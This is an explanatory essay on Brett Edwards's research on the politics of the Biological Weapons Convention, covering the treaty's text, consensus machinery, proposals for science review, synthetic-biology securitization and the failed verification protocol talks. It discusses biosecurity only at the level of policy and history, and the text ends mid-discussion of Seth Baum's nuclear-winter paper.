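# Brett Edwards on the politics of the Biological Weapons Convention

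## What is the Biological Weapons Convention, and how does Brett Edwards study it?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty under which most of the world's governments have given up biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975 as the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Brett Edwards, a Senior Lecturer at the University of Bath, studies the politics of that ban. Edwards examines how diplomats interpret it and how governments and scientists come to see a new biotechnology as a threat to it.

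Before 1972, international law restricted only the use of biological weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol condemned chemical and biological warfare, but Edwards, Novossiolova and colleagues explain in *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022) that it left states free to develop the weapons, and to use them in retaliation or against countries outside the agreement. During the Second World War, Britain stockpiled anthrax cattle cakes for use against Germany, and Japan waged biological warfare in Manchuria. The BWC extended the prohibition to making and keeping biological weapons.

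The treaty now has 189 states parties (countries bound by it), according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' treaty page, *Biological Weapons Convention*. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists Comoros as the 188th, in February 2025, and Kiribati as the 189th, that May. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a total of 190, though it counts the same two accessions. The UN number is safer because the Unit, which is the treaty's secretariat, numbers each new party in order. Four more states, including Egypt and Syria, have signed but not ratified the treaty, and another four, including Israel, have done neither.

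### What the treaty bans

Under Article I, as reproduced by UNODA, states undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, whatever their origin, if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

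The Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose rather than by a list. A state may hold an agent only if it has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose, a test specialists call the general purpose criterion. Botulinum toxin, for example, is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject minute doses of it to relax muscles in spasm. A company may lawfully make it for hospitals, while a government that makes it to fill a spray tank breaks Article I. A government that claimed a medical purpose for a stock of several kilograms would struggle to justify the quantity.

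The criterion is attractive because it does not go out of date. In the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), the legal scholar Barry de Vries describes the wording as broad and technologically neutral, so that it covers agents and techniques nobody had imagined in 1972. But purpose is hard to observe, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can hold the same organisms and much of the same equipment. This is the root of what specialists call the dual-use problem, which is that the same research or technology can serve peaceful or hostile ends.

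Article I does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. De Vries explains that negotiators were reluctant to create a parallel to the Geneva Protocol, which already prohibited their use and also covered chemical weapons. At later conferences, states parties recorded their shared understanding that Article I rules out use too. Much of the treaty has developed through such agreed readings of its text, which has only fifteen articles.

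Five of the other articles come up constantly in arguments about the BWC:

- Article IV requires each state to take whatever national measures it needs to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.
- Article V commits states to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise over the treaty's aims or application.
- Article VI gives states the right to ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, and obliges them to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens.
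- Article VII commits states to assist any state party exposed to danger by a violation.
- Article X gives states the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and a duty to facilitate it.

Article X is a large part of the bargain for many governments, though it may look out of place in a disarmament treaty. De Vries notes that many states of the Global South press countries with stronger biotechnology industries to share more. Exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell and to whom.

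### The machinery

Article XII provides for a conference in Geneva every five years to review how the treaty is working. States parties have held nine of these review conferences, the first in 1980 and the most recent in 2022, a year late because of the pandemic. The tenth is due in 2027. Each successful conference ends in a final document, where governments record their additional understandings of the treaty's text. Edwards and colleagues regard these understandings as fundamental to how the treaty has developed.

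Since the early 2000s, states parties have held a programme of smaller meetings, called the intersessional process, between the five-yearly review conferences. It began because governments wanted a way to keep talking after negotiations on a verification protocol, a legally binding addition on declarations and inspections, collapsed in 2001. Experts then met each year, and their discussions informed an annual Meeting of States Parties. Between 2017 and 2021 the expert meetings covered five themes, including scientific developments and national implementation. The 2022 review conference changed the programme by setting up a Working Group on strengthening the treaty, with fifteen meeting days a year. The group's tenth session is due to open on 7 December 2026, with the Meeting of States Parties a week later.

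All these bodies work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state party objects. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegations rarely get everything they want but can agree as long as each thinks the gains outweigh the losses. Negotiators usually settle a document paragraph by paragraph, and each paragraph stays provisional until they have accepted the whole. If the whole fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted earlier, so a single determined delegation can undo months of work by others.

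Between meetings, governments are supposed to exchange information through confidence-building measures, which the second review conference created in 1986 and later conferences revised. Their reports, due by 15 April each year, cover research centres and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes, vaccine plants, and efforts to encourage open publication. Participation has risen, but the record, as of September 2025, was 113 reports in a year, or about three in five states parties. A report proves little by itself, because governments describe their own laboratories and the exchange includes no inspectors to check what they write.

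The BWC Implementation Support Unit collects these reports, organises the meetings and helps governments with national laws. States parties created it in 2006 and pay for it themselves, although it sits within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. It had three staff for years, until the 2022 review conference raised the number to four.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded in 1993, is better equipped than the Biological Weapons Convention. Its text is much longer, with 24 articles and three annexes, and it has a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All members meet in a Conference of the States Parties, and an Executive Council of 41 elected states oversees the work between conferences. A Technical Secretariat carries out the work, and its inspectors visit chemical sites and check that states destroy their stockpiles. States are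 legally required to make declarations. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes the rule that each state party "shall make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities".

OPCW members can also vote. In December 2021 they adopted a decision against law enforcement use of aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system, with 85 states in favour, 10 against and 33 abstaining. Under the BWC's consensus practice, any one of the ten opponents could have blocked it. Edwards and colleagues call the decision a major advance but also describe its adoption as contested. A drawback of voting is that states have less reason to feel bound by an interpretation they voted against.

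Commentators often call the BWC weak for lacking such institutions. In a report for CBW Events, Guthrie accepts that they are missing but observes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. Nobody can test that judgement directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the treaty. But it suggests that there is more to explain than inspectors and secretariats, and Edwards's training equips him to study the rest.

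### Edwards's route to the subject

Edwards studied biology and politics at Aston University, graduating in 2008, and took a master's degree in biotechnological law and ethics at Sheffield in 2009, according to his author profile at The Conversation. He completed a doctorate at Bath in 2014, funded by the Wellcome Trust, which also paid for a three-month fellowship at Parliament's science office in 2013. His thesis, *The Ethics and Governance of Dual-Use Synthetic Biology* (2014), compares how the United States and the United Kingdom responded between 2003 and 2012 to fears that someone might misuse synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms.

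Around the same time, Edwards worked on the Biochemical Security 2030 project, which brought scientists and universities together with security services to consider where advances in biology and chemistry might lead. The project included ten policy briefs and a two-day conference at the Royal Society in November 2014 with speakers from the OPCW, according to the University of Bath's *Improving the response to technological biological and chemical threats*. Edwards's short book, *Insecurity and Emerging Biotechnology* (2019), extended the thesis's questions from the national to the international level. Since September 2021 Edwards has also made a podcast, Poisons and Pestilence, on the history of chemical and biological warfare. Its episode list, *A History of Biological and Chemical Warfare*, starts with prehistoric poison arrows and includes a two-part special on Cold War trials in which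 British government scientists spread zinc cadmium sulphide, and later live bacteria, over populated parts of the UK.

### A constructivist approach

Edwards describes his research as qualitative and constructivist. Constructivists in international relations hold that governments act partly on shared ideas about what is acceptable, which people established and have to maintain. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, in this case that no one should use or possess biological weapons. Edwards's University of Bath profile singles out an interest in how "norms, values and authority are reproduced and contested", especially when someone defines a problem as "technical".

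When officials call a question technical, they are also deciding who may answer it. If they treat mail-order DNA as a matter of laboratory safety, it goes to safety committees and the scientists who sit on them. If they treat it as a matter of terrorism, it goes to security agencies, which have quite different powers and habits. The chemistry does not by itself determine which label they choose. The separate treaties for biological and chemical weapons are another example. Toxins such as ricin fall under both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and one treaty could conceivably have covered everything. Drawing on earlier historical work, Edwards and colleagues attribute the split to a British-led initiative of the late 1960s, which put biological weapons first because agreement on them looked easier. They describe that choice as political rather than technical.

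For the thesis, Edwards turned this outlook into a method based on securitization theory, which explains how an issue comes to count as a security threat, typically because somebody with standing presents it as one and an audience accepts the claim. Edwards found that the theory gave too little detail about what happens inside government, and added two models of policymaking. In the first, a linear model, policy moves through a series of stages. In the second, developed by the political scientist John Kingdon, problems, proposals and political circumstances run in separate streams, and policy changes when the streams meet. Edwards drew evidence from documents and from interviews with scientists, academics and people who shape policy.

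This kind of research is good at showing why one danger gets a committee and another gets ignored, but it is much less good at measuring danger. Showing that officials framed a risk narrowly does not establish whether the risk was large. The case studies in the thesis also concern Washington and London, where a government can legislate or fund a programme if it chooses to. The convention has no such government and its 189 member states decide by consensus, so what holds for gene-synthesis policy in two wealthy countries may not carry over to it.

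### Who said what

Edwards's sole-authored texts relevant to the BWC are his thesis, his 2019 book, a 2024 textbook chapter on biological weapons from the ancient world to 1945, and a short article for the security news site The Cipher Brief. Most of his detailed advice on the treaty is co-written. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* (2021) has six authors, with Edwards listed fourth. The same six updated its summary and recommendations in the 2022 paper for the journal Frontiers in Political Science, with Edwards listed first. In March 2022 he was one of eleven researchers behind Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues' *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, on the UK's biological security strategy.

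The Frontiers paper has six authors, who report broad agreement but add, in an unusual disclaimer, that no recommendation "should be taken to reflect the view of any individual listed author". The order of names does not help to distinguish them, since it changed between the paper's two versions while the group stayed the same, and all six are credited with a substantial contribution. So "Edwards argues" is accurate only for the texts that Edwards wrote alone. Claims from the Frontiers paper should be attributed to Edwards and colleagues, and claims from the 2021 report to Shang and colleagues, even where they closely resemble something in the thesis or the book.

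The field is also small. Malcolm Dando, who co-wrote all three collective texts, was the external examiner of the thesis, and its acknowledgements thank Richard Guthrie for information and contacts. Agreement among these people is useful, but it is not fully independent because they know one another.

The rule matters most where Edwards's solo and co-written work sound alike. In The Cipher Brief, Edwards writes that interest in developing biological weapons is now the mark of a "desperate pariah state or terrorist group", and credits international efforts with taking away the weapons' legitimacy. Edwards and colleagues write that maintaining the norm against these weapons is "an active process", in which people often have to solve the same political and technical problems repeatedly. The second passage could be read as a summary of Edwards's whole approach, but six people wrote it.

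## Why does the treaty struggle to keep up with new science?

The general purpose criterion keeps the wording of the ban from going out of date, but governments' knowledge of the science quickly becomes outdated. The BWC has no standing group of scientists to notice when a new technique makes a weapon easier to build or an export control easier to evade. Article XII requires review conferences to take new scientific developments into account, but they meet only every five years.

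Governments have known about the gap for decades. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) trace proposals for filling it to 1980, when Argentina asked for a periodic evaluation of science. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany suggested a group of scientific experts in 1986, and the European Union suggested an advisory panel in 2001. Meanwhile, the amount of science to review grew. Revill and colleagues found that researchers in 31 countries published articles on biotechnology in 1990, and researchers in 113 countries did so in 2018.

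SIPRI lists four more proposals for the 2011 review conference: an annual agenda item (India), a dedicated stream of work (Britain), a working group (Australia, Japan and New Zealand) and an open-ended committee (South Africa). The conference settled for the lightest of these, a standing item on the agenda of the annual meetings. Edwards criticised this system five years later.

### Two kinds of worry

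In his 2016 article for The Cipher Brief, published some months before the next review conference, Edwards begins by saying that changes in science and in the character of conflict make it very hard to predict whether, how or why anyone will develop biological weapons. He then separates two sets of concerns.

One set of questions is about particular advances. Edwards's example is DNA synthesis, the chemical manufacture of DNA to order. The question is whether it makes an attack more likely or more damaging, or whether its novelty leads people to overestimate the danger. States need to separate "fear of the new" from concerns that deserve attention, so that they can discuss the serious ones and specialists can debunk the rest. Evidence can settle much of this. For example, a virologist can say which viruses a competent laboratory could rebuild from purchased DNA, and what else it would need.

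The other set, which Edwards considers more widespread, treats an advance as a symbol of broader trends that could irreversibly damage the whole system of control. His examples include military interest in explosives made by biological synthesis, cyborg insects and neuroscience. He also raises questions about biodefence research that develops techniques for producing ever deadlier pathogens, and asks whether faith in laboratory safety and public health gives a false sense of security.

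Debunking does little to settle worries like these. Even if experts showed that an insect fitted with electronics would make a hopeless weapon, the main concern would remain that armed forces are investing in biotechnology while the BWC gives other governments no reliable way to check what they are doing. Edwards writes that such concerns "may call for a different response" but does not specify one. His examples suggest political remedies, such as more openness about military programmes and clearer agreement on what research a defensive purpose can justify.

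Edwards thought a convincing review process would be a good first step on both fronts. He said the purpose of the existing process, and the criteria for measuring its effectiveness, were "at best described as ambiguous". A year of good presentations would count as a success if the aim was to brief diplomats, but could count as a failure if the aim was to prompt action. He was also unsure how well the process helped states even to tell the two kinds of concern apart, let alone decide what to do about them.

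Revill and colleagues summarise more mundane faults that the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, listed in the same year. States fixed the topics five years in advance, non-specialists contributed too much, and governments' specific questions went unanswered. It was also hard to get invited experts to explain what their subject meant for the treaty. Edwards saw the problem as a lack of organisation more than of knowledge. He believed that much of the necessary expertise already existed, scattered among government departments, scientific organisations and industry, and that the Swiss delegation had done much of the conceptual groundwork.

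Edwards distinguishes worries about a single advance from worries about a trend, and a technology such as DNA synthesis can raise either kind. No finding about a single advance can refute a worry about a trend, so a review body that accepted every such worry could never finish its review. The article does not address this problem.

### How synthetic biology became a security concern

Edwards's thesis helps to explain why governments find it easier to deal with particular advances than with trends. Officials and experts in the United States and Britain had many scenarios for the misuse of synthetic biology, but very few led to any policy. The scenarios he records include terrorists synthesising a controlled pathogen, an accidental escape from a laboratory, criminals making drugs such as LSD, a student prank, and scientists contributing to a secret state weapons programme.

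Timing is part of the explanation. In the early 2000s the scientist Robert Carlson compared DNA synthesis to the semiconductor industry and predicted that its cost could fall exponentially. Excitement about the science coincided with heightened fear of bioterrorism after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Edwards argues that inflated expectations of the science and a lively "bioterror imagination" together generated dual-use worries on an unprecedented scale, though he does not call these worries irrational. Hype was also useful to people who wanted to get an issue onto an agenda, such as the lack of a convincing science review at the BWC.

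A British case shows how quickly officials could narrow the concern. In 2006 a Guardian journalist ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA, slightly altered to stay within the law, from a UK company and had it delivered to a private address in London. At an interdepartmental meeting that followed, officials concentrated on whether small terrorist groups could misuse the short strands of DNA then in common use, and left aside the gene-length sequences that specialist firms were starting to sell. They relied on existing safety systems and expected "key organisations" to alert the government to any significant advance.

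Industry moved first on longer sequences. European companies founded an association in 2007 and agreed the next year to work on common methods of screening customers' orders. But it consisted of five or six people working in their spare time, with up to about €10,000 a year. The US government later produced its own detailed screening guidelines.

Edwards concludes from these cases that officials took up the dangers their existing laboratory safety and security systems could handle, while other concerns dropped out of the discussion. Screening suited them because a company can compare an order with the genetic sequences of listed pathogens, and everyone involved could accept this measure. Nobody had an equivalent test for whether an experiment was too dangerous to perform or publish, so experts still had to judge, and their judgements were disputed.

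The largest omission was misuse by states. Edwards found no significant policy activity in either country on the risk that a government might turn synthetic biology into weapons. This surprised him, because both countries had discussed the field in their BWC submissions since 2006 and military funders in both were investing in it. He thought most of that military work was harmless, and much of it was research on better ways to make conventional materials and medical treatments. But he worried that in the longer term, early investment might lead to more aggressive projects or weaken states' confidence that others would not pursue biological weapons. He expressed the same worry about trends in an article two years later, in 2016. His finding about policy activity covers only what was publicly known up to 2012, and intelligence agencies may have been doing more than he could see.

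*Synthetic Biology as a Techno-Scientific Field of Security Concern*, the third chapter of Edwards's 2019 book, describes a field marked by "hype, ambiguity, institution building and power struggles". He argues that such fields are subject to security politics and also help shape how states approach security. The book separates three problems that policymakers tend to find mixed together: the ethical responsibilities of innovators, the effects of new technology on society, and competition between states.

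Competition between states is especially hard for international bodies to handle. In chapter 6 of *Synthetic Biology and Dilemmas of Insecurity*, Edwards (2019) argues that countries increasingly need a global approach to new technology for their own security, but that national security preoccupations still limit which concerns the UN system can take up. By that reasoning, a BWC meeting can discuss genome editing in general far more easily than a particular member's defence laboratories.

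### Was the threat exaggerated?

Some specialists thought that much of the alarm about synthetic biology was misplaced. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, challenge the "myths" behind the routine claim that the field increases the danger of misuse. Jefferson (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, reports that participants in a workshop at King's College London, where all three worked, agreed that synthetic biology had not yet made biology easy to engineer.

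Much of the discussion concerned tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the laboratory bench and cannot get from a written protocol. A lack of it had hampered large, well-funded state weapons programmes, so a small group or a novice with mail-order DNA would presumably struggle too. Participants also pointed out that other branches of engineering still depend on skilled people and large infrastructure, so biology would still need both if it became an engineering discipline.

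Some workshop participants, however, thought it was only a matter of time before biology became easy to engineer. The discussion led to the advice to watch trends rather than absolutes, since synthetic biology would probably make the work easier even if it never made it easy. Lentzos (2016), in *Biology's Misuse Potential*, puts more weight on the trend, writing that scientific advances are "significantly eroding technological barriers" to acquiring and using biological weapons. This is consistent with the earlier paper she co-wrote, since the barriers can still be high while they are falling.

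Other specialists worry mainly about the controls. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* describes concern among scholars and practitioners that the field is outpacing safety and security measures, which governments designed around known pathogens and earlier forms of genetic modification. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) proposes bringing DNA synthesis into future BWC work through a joint initiative on best practice in screening, and harmonising national and international controls. Specialists are still asking states parties to address DNA synthesis ten years after Edwards used it as an example of what a good review might resolve.

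The sceptics' findings support Edwards's warning about fear of the new, but the workshop also suggests that such findings can go out of date. A panel that found in 2014 that DNA synthesis was no great help to terrorists would have to review that conclusion as the techniques improved. Neither side's evidence helps much in judging whether military research is eroding trust between governments. That depends on what states intend and what they let others see, so better measurements of how hard it is to build a virus will not settle it.

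### The remedies in the collective papers

In 2021, Shang and colleagues recommended that states use an agreed review process to assess and manage the security implications of life-science research. They mentioned proposals for a designated review body and a model code of conduct for biologists. In the 2022 update, Edwards and colleagues listed three possible measures: a scientific advisory body, suitable methods and tools for assessing risk, and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists.

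In his thesis, Edwards contrasts screening, where companies had a common standard, with dangerous experiments, where nobody did. This contrast supports the case for agreed methods of assessment. Edwards and colleagues give the example of genome editing, which may help doctors fight disease but may also help someone develop a more sophisticated weapon. If scientists from rival countries used the same method to assess such a technique, they could at least identify where they disagree. Edwards and colleagues do not say which method states should adopt, and political disagreement about the results would probably remain under any method.

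The Tianjin Guidelines set out ten elements for promoting norms of responsible science, which institutions can use to write or revise their own codes of conduct. China and other states presented them to BWC members in 2021. The collective recommendation changed accordingly, from developing a code in the 2021 report to the "full and effective implementation" of the Guidelines in the 2022 paper.

Codes reach people in laboratories, who may notice a problem long before a diplomat does. A code may stop a careless experiment, but it has little influence over a defence ministry's decision to fund one. Edwards opens his own book with Google employees' protest against Project Maven, a US military contract for software to analyse drone footage, after which the company issued ethical principles. He argues that focusing on what innovators can foresee narrows the debate arbitrarily and may encourage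 uncritical acceptance of the wider structures of investment and oversight. The collective papers do not rely on codes alone, since they present them as a way to strengthen the review process.

### Who should review the science?

Governments disagree about who should sit on an advisory body, and neither collective paper settles the question. Revill and colleagues surveyed the states parties, then numbering 183, and received 42 replies. All but three called a review mechanism "essential" or "important". The doubters said it was not justified without verification, or before the treaty had an institution to promote peaceful cooperation under Article X. Revill and colleagues warn that the replies are not statistically representative, and the governments that replied may well have been keener than the rest.

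Supporters of the mechanism also wanted different things from it. Sixteen of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states thought international cooperation was an important or essential subject for it, compared with seven of 16 in the Western Group. Many Western governments would use the mechanism mainly to look for risks, while many developing countries would also need it to help them gain access to technology.

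The main designs differ as follows.

| Design | Who would sit on it | Who would set its agenda | What states might fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing board | About 20 experts drawn from the regional groups | States parties, possibly with a smaller body to handle new requests | Exclusion, gaps in expertise, and members who follow their government's line |
| Open-ended group | Experts nominated by any state party | The annual Meeting of States Parties | Higher costs and a drift from science into politics |
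| Hybrid | A limited group of experts combined with open participation | Still to be agreed; states could choose broad themes and experts the precise questions | Probably a dispute over which part has the final say |

Russia proposed a board of 20 members, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed one of 21. The United States and Britain preferred an open-ended process. Sweden also preferred an open-ended process in a 2016 joint paper with Finland and Norway, which suggests that positions can change. In the survey, 23 states favoured limited membership and 12 favoured some form of open participation. Some of the 12 saw this as a matter of principle, and one wrote that all states parties have the right to take part in any discussion under the convention.

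The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board offers some guidance. It has 25 members and brings in further expertise through temporary working groups, guest speakers and workshops, so a small board can still draw on a wide range of knowledge. Independence is harder to arrange. Revill and colleagues cite Katie Smallwood's finding that some members of the board had kept or developed very close relationships with their national delegations. Revill is not a wholly detached judge of Edwards's case for a review, since the two had already written together about synthetic biology under both treaties in *A decade of synthetic biology* (2016).

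Control of the agenda may matter more than membership. The OPCW's Director-General can put questions to its board, but the BWC has no such official. If states chose topics only at review conferences, an urgent development might wait five years. Choosing every year would be quicker but would still require agreement. Scientists could pick their own questions within a framework set by states, though Revill and colleagues doubt this is politically feasible.

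Each choice affects which of Edwards's two kinds of worry is considered. Under the consensus rule, states might readily agree to a study of DNA synthesis, but a study of one member's biodefence programme would need that member's consent. Leaving the choice to scientists would not entirely solve the problem, because, as Edwards observes in the thesis, even systematic searches for new risks tend to focus on immediate challenges and leave out longer-term ones.

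A hybrid mechanism could give every government a place in the discussion while a smaller group did the detailed analysis. This is an obvious compromise for a treaty that works by consensus, and Revill and colleagues encourage states to explore it. The Working Group has been considering the choice since 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference asked it to recommend a mechanism to review and assess relevant science and advise states parties. That purpose is clearer than the one Edwards complained about in 2016, but it leaves open how far the advice should go. In the survey, 36 of the 42 states wanted analysis from such a body and 32 wanted recommendations. However, scientists may know little about the politics of the treaty, and governments could find a recommendation harder to ignore than a briefing.

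## How is the ban upheld without inspections?

Scientists who review new techniques can tell governments which weapons have become easier to make, but not whether anyone is making them. The BWC gives nobody the routine job of finding out. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. Edwards and colleagues recount that outsiders learned part of the truth from an accidental anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and that Russia acknowledged the breach only after the Cold War. The extent of Iraq's and South Africa's weapons programmes also became known in the 1990s. In the same decade, governments tried to add a system of checks to the treaty and failed.

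### The protocol talks

In September 1994 a special conference of states parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate the verification protocol. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote the group's mandate, under which the measures were to be reliable and cost-effective but also "as non-intrusive as possible". These aims conflict, because a less intrusive visit to a company is likely to reveal less.

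By 2001 the group's chairman had produced a full text. It would have required each state to declare its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain work with listed agents, such as genetically modifying them or turning them into aerosols. Officials from a new international organisation would have followed up the declarations, partly through visits, and investigated suspected violations.

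The United States had asked for most of these measures in July 1998, when it joined 28 other states in a working paper that called for declarations, visits, rapid investigations and an independent organisation with a small permanent staff. But on 25 July 2001 its ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the chairman's text, telling the group that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons". In the US view, the protocol would do little to deter a government that wanted such weapons and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Edwards and colleagues give a much shorter account, in which the talks collapsed because the United States withdrew its support over concerns that included the system's effectiveness and costs.

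In 2010 Mahley gave a less tidy explanation, which Dando and Whitby also quote. He recalled that senior political leaders in Washington had never made the protocol a priority, so government agencies studied other countries' proposals closely enough to find fault with them, but nobody made the agencies come up with something better. This is one participant's memory, though it is somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on his own side. It suggests that the protocol failed partly because biology is hard to inspect and partly because the most powerful government in the negotiations had not tried very hard to solve the problem.

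States parties have disagreed ever since about what to do instead. Some want a comprehensive agreement covering verification and the treaty's other weaknesses. Others prefer to adopt each measure when governments are ready for it. Both positions make sense as bargaining. In a comprehensive deal, a government that mainly wants access to technology can accept inspections in exchange for it. Incremental steps bring small gains sooner, but a government that agrees to the easy measures may never get the harder ones.

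Edwards and colleagues twice say that states are "ostensibly" divided over reviving the protocol talks, and they have reason to be cautious. Dando and Whitby note that some states that had appeared to drag their feet in the 1990s became keen advocates of verification after the talks failed. A government can call for inspections with little risk when it is confident another government will block them.

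### What the existing measures can detect

Most of the practical advice in the 2022 paper concerns measures that need no new treaty. Edwards and colleagues want states to improve the confidence-building measures, which are annual reports on laboratories and outbreaks, and to update these measures regularly as the biotechnology industry changes. For example, they think a state should declare vaccine plants licensed by a foreign government as well as those licensed by its own. Otherwise a factory that produces only for export could be missing from its host country's report.

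These reports are most useful when somebody compares them with other information. If scientists publish work from a high-security laboratory that their government has not declared, a diplomat or an independent researcher can ask why. Edwards and colleagues note that civil society plays a growing role in this open-source monitoring. The comparison fails when a facility is secret and its staff publish nothing, and a government would presumably run a weapons programme that way.

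In a peer review, a government voluntarily lets others examine how it carries out its obligations. Edwards and colleagues recommend using these exercises more, which they think can help states learn from one another and encourage a "culture of trust". Visiting experts might notice weak licensing rules or a poorly secured collection of pathogens. They are unlikely to find a weapons programme, because a government with one could decline to take part or keep them away from the relevant buildings.

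The UN Secretary-General's mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, allows prompt investigation of alleged chemical or biological weapons use. The Secretary-General used it in March 2013 after allegations of chemical attacks in Syria, according to the Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage?*. After a suspicious outbreak, investigators could take samples and interview patients to help establish whether the disease was natural. The arguments over the origin of COVID-19 suggest that the answer may be hard to reach and harder to get accepted. Edwards and colleagues discuss strengthening the mechanism as part of preparing for and responding to an attack. Its investigators look into alleged use, so they would have no reason to visit a country that was secretly building a stockpile.

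### Would inspections work for biology?

Dando and Whitby believe the BWC will need declarations, visits and inspections to be effective, broadly like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They draw on a University of Bradford project that supplied diplomats with dozens of papers during the protocol talks. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, led the project. Dando co-wrote several of the papers, including one from August 2001 that called the US rejection "a huge mistake". Dando and Whitby are therefore partly defending their own side of an old dispute in the 2024 article.

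The Bradford researchers argued that Washington had judged the protocol by the wrong test. They said it was meant to make relevant work more visible, so that states would gradually gain confidence in one another, and not to verify compliance in the narrow sense of proving that a country had no weapons. Inspectors never obtain complete information under any arms control treaty, but a visit can still settle or strengthen a suspicion. Without the protocol, governments would have to rely on press reports and intelligence estimates. The researchers thought that intelligence analysts tend to assume the worst and may mistake lawful research for something sinister. They also cited John Gee, then deputy head of the OPCW, who said that declarations under the chemical treaty had answered many questions on which governments previously had to guess.

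Sceptics reply that inspectors would have too little to look for in biology. Gronvall (2015), in *Deterring conflict, getting to zero*, points out that a government can disguise a biological weapons plant as a legitimate pharmaceutical or biotechnology facility. The plant doesn't need the large site of a nuclear weapons programme, or any material as hard to obtain as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chemical inspectors also had an easier start, because several countries declared stockpiles that the inspectors could watch being destroyed, whereas no state has declared a biological stockpile since the BWC took effect. Dando and Whitby answer that now the declared chemical weapons are gone, the task under both treaties is to prevent new weapons, in industries where almost everything has a peaceful use.

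In 1998 the United States destroyed Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, because it suspected the factory of making chemical weapons. Baum (2015), in *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, uses the confusion over Al-Shifa to show how harmless a weapons facility can look. Baum considers monitoring biological weapons difficult but not impossible. The case also shows the danger of acting on intelligence alone, since an inspection beforehand might have cleared the matter up.

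Much of this disagreement is about what would count as success. Mahley asked whether the protocol could establish that a country was complying, and the Bradford researchers largely conceded that it could not. They asked whether governments would know more with it than without it, and they probably would. It is harder to say whether the extra knowledge would justify the cost and the risk to commercial secrets, or whether a cheat who passed an inspection would falsely reassure everyone. The definition of a biological warfare programme in the US government's 2024 compliance report depends on leaders' approval and the intention behind the work. An inspector might find an aerosol device or a training manual, but could only infer approval and intention.

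Edwards and colleagues do not take a side. They want states to work on "developing compliance mechanisms" but leave open what these should be and whether they should be legally binding. They expected verification to come up again at the 2022 review conference and hoped that progress on other matters would not depend on it. Their position favours the incremental approach in practice, although they never formally endorse it. Dando and Whitby, who co-wrote the paper, go well beyond what the group agreed in their later article.

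### Verification returns to the agenda

The US had treated verification as a closed subject for two decades until the 2022 review conference, where Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins said that states should explore which measures might now be effective, including "possible verification measures". Her statement was not an endorsement of the old protocol. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini, said afterwards that the new Working Group could consider any measure, including legally binding ones.

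Dando and Whitby have made the most definite proposal since then, which is to start from the three elements of the 2001 text. They accept that the life sciences have advanced a great deal but point out that the revolution in biology was already under way when negotiators wrote the draft. They do not offer a new text, and much of the 2001 text would need revising. For instance, a list of facilities that made sense in 2001 might miss a company that synthesises DNA to order. There may also be a middle course between a comprehensive agreement and separate steps. Dando and Whitby cite a 2022 proposal by N. Cropper and colleagues for a "modular-incremental" verification protocol, a phrase that suggests a binding agreement assembled in parts.

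The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification as one of seven areas on which the Working Group has to make recommendations. After the August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left for all seven. That is far too little time to design an inspection system, given that the Ad Hoc Group failed to agree on one in almost seven years. The Working Group could more realistically recommend that experts keep studying the question after the 2027 review conference.

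### Why these weapons are banned at all

Everyone in the verification debate assumes that biological weapons should stay banned. Seth Baum questioned that assumption in a 2015 paper that was mainly about nuclear war. Baum, who runs a think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was worried about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. In one scenario he cites, India and Pakistan each explode 50 roughly Hiroshima-sized bombs, putting at least two billion people at risk of starvation. He proposed a worldwide limit of about 50 nuclear weapons, at a time when countries held some 16,000.

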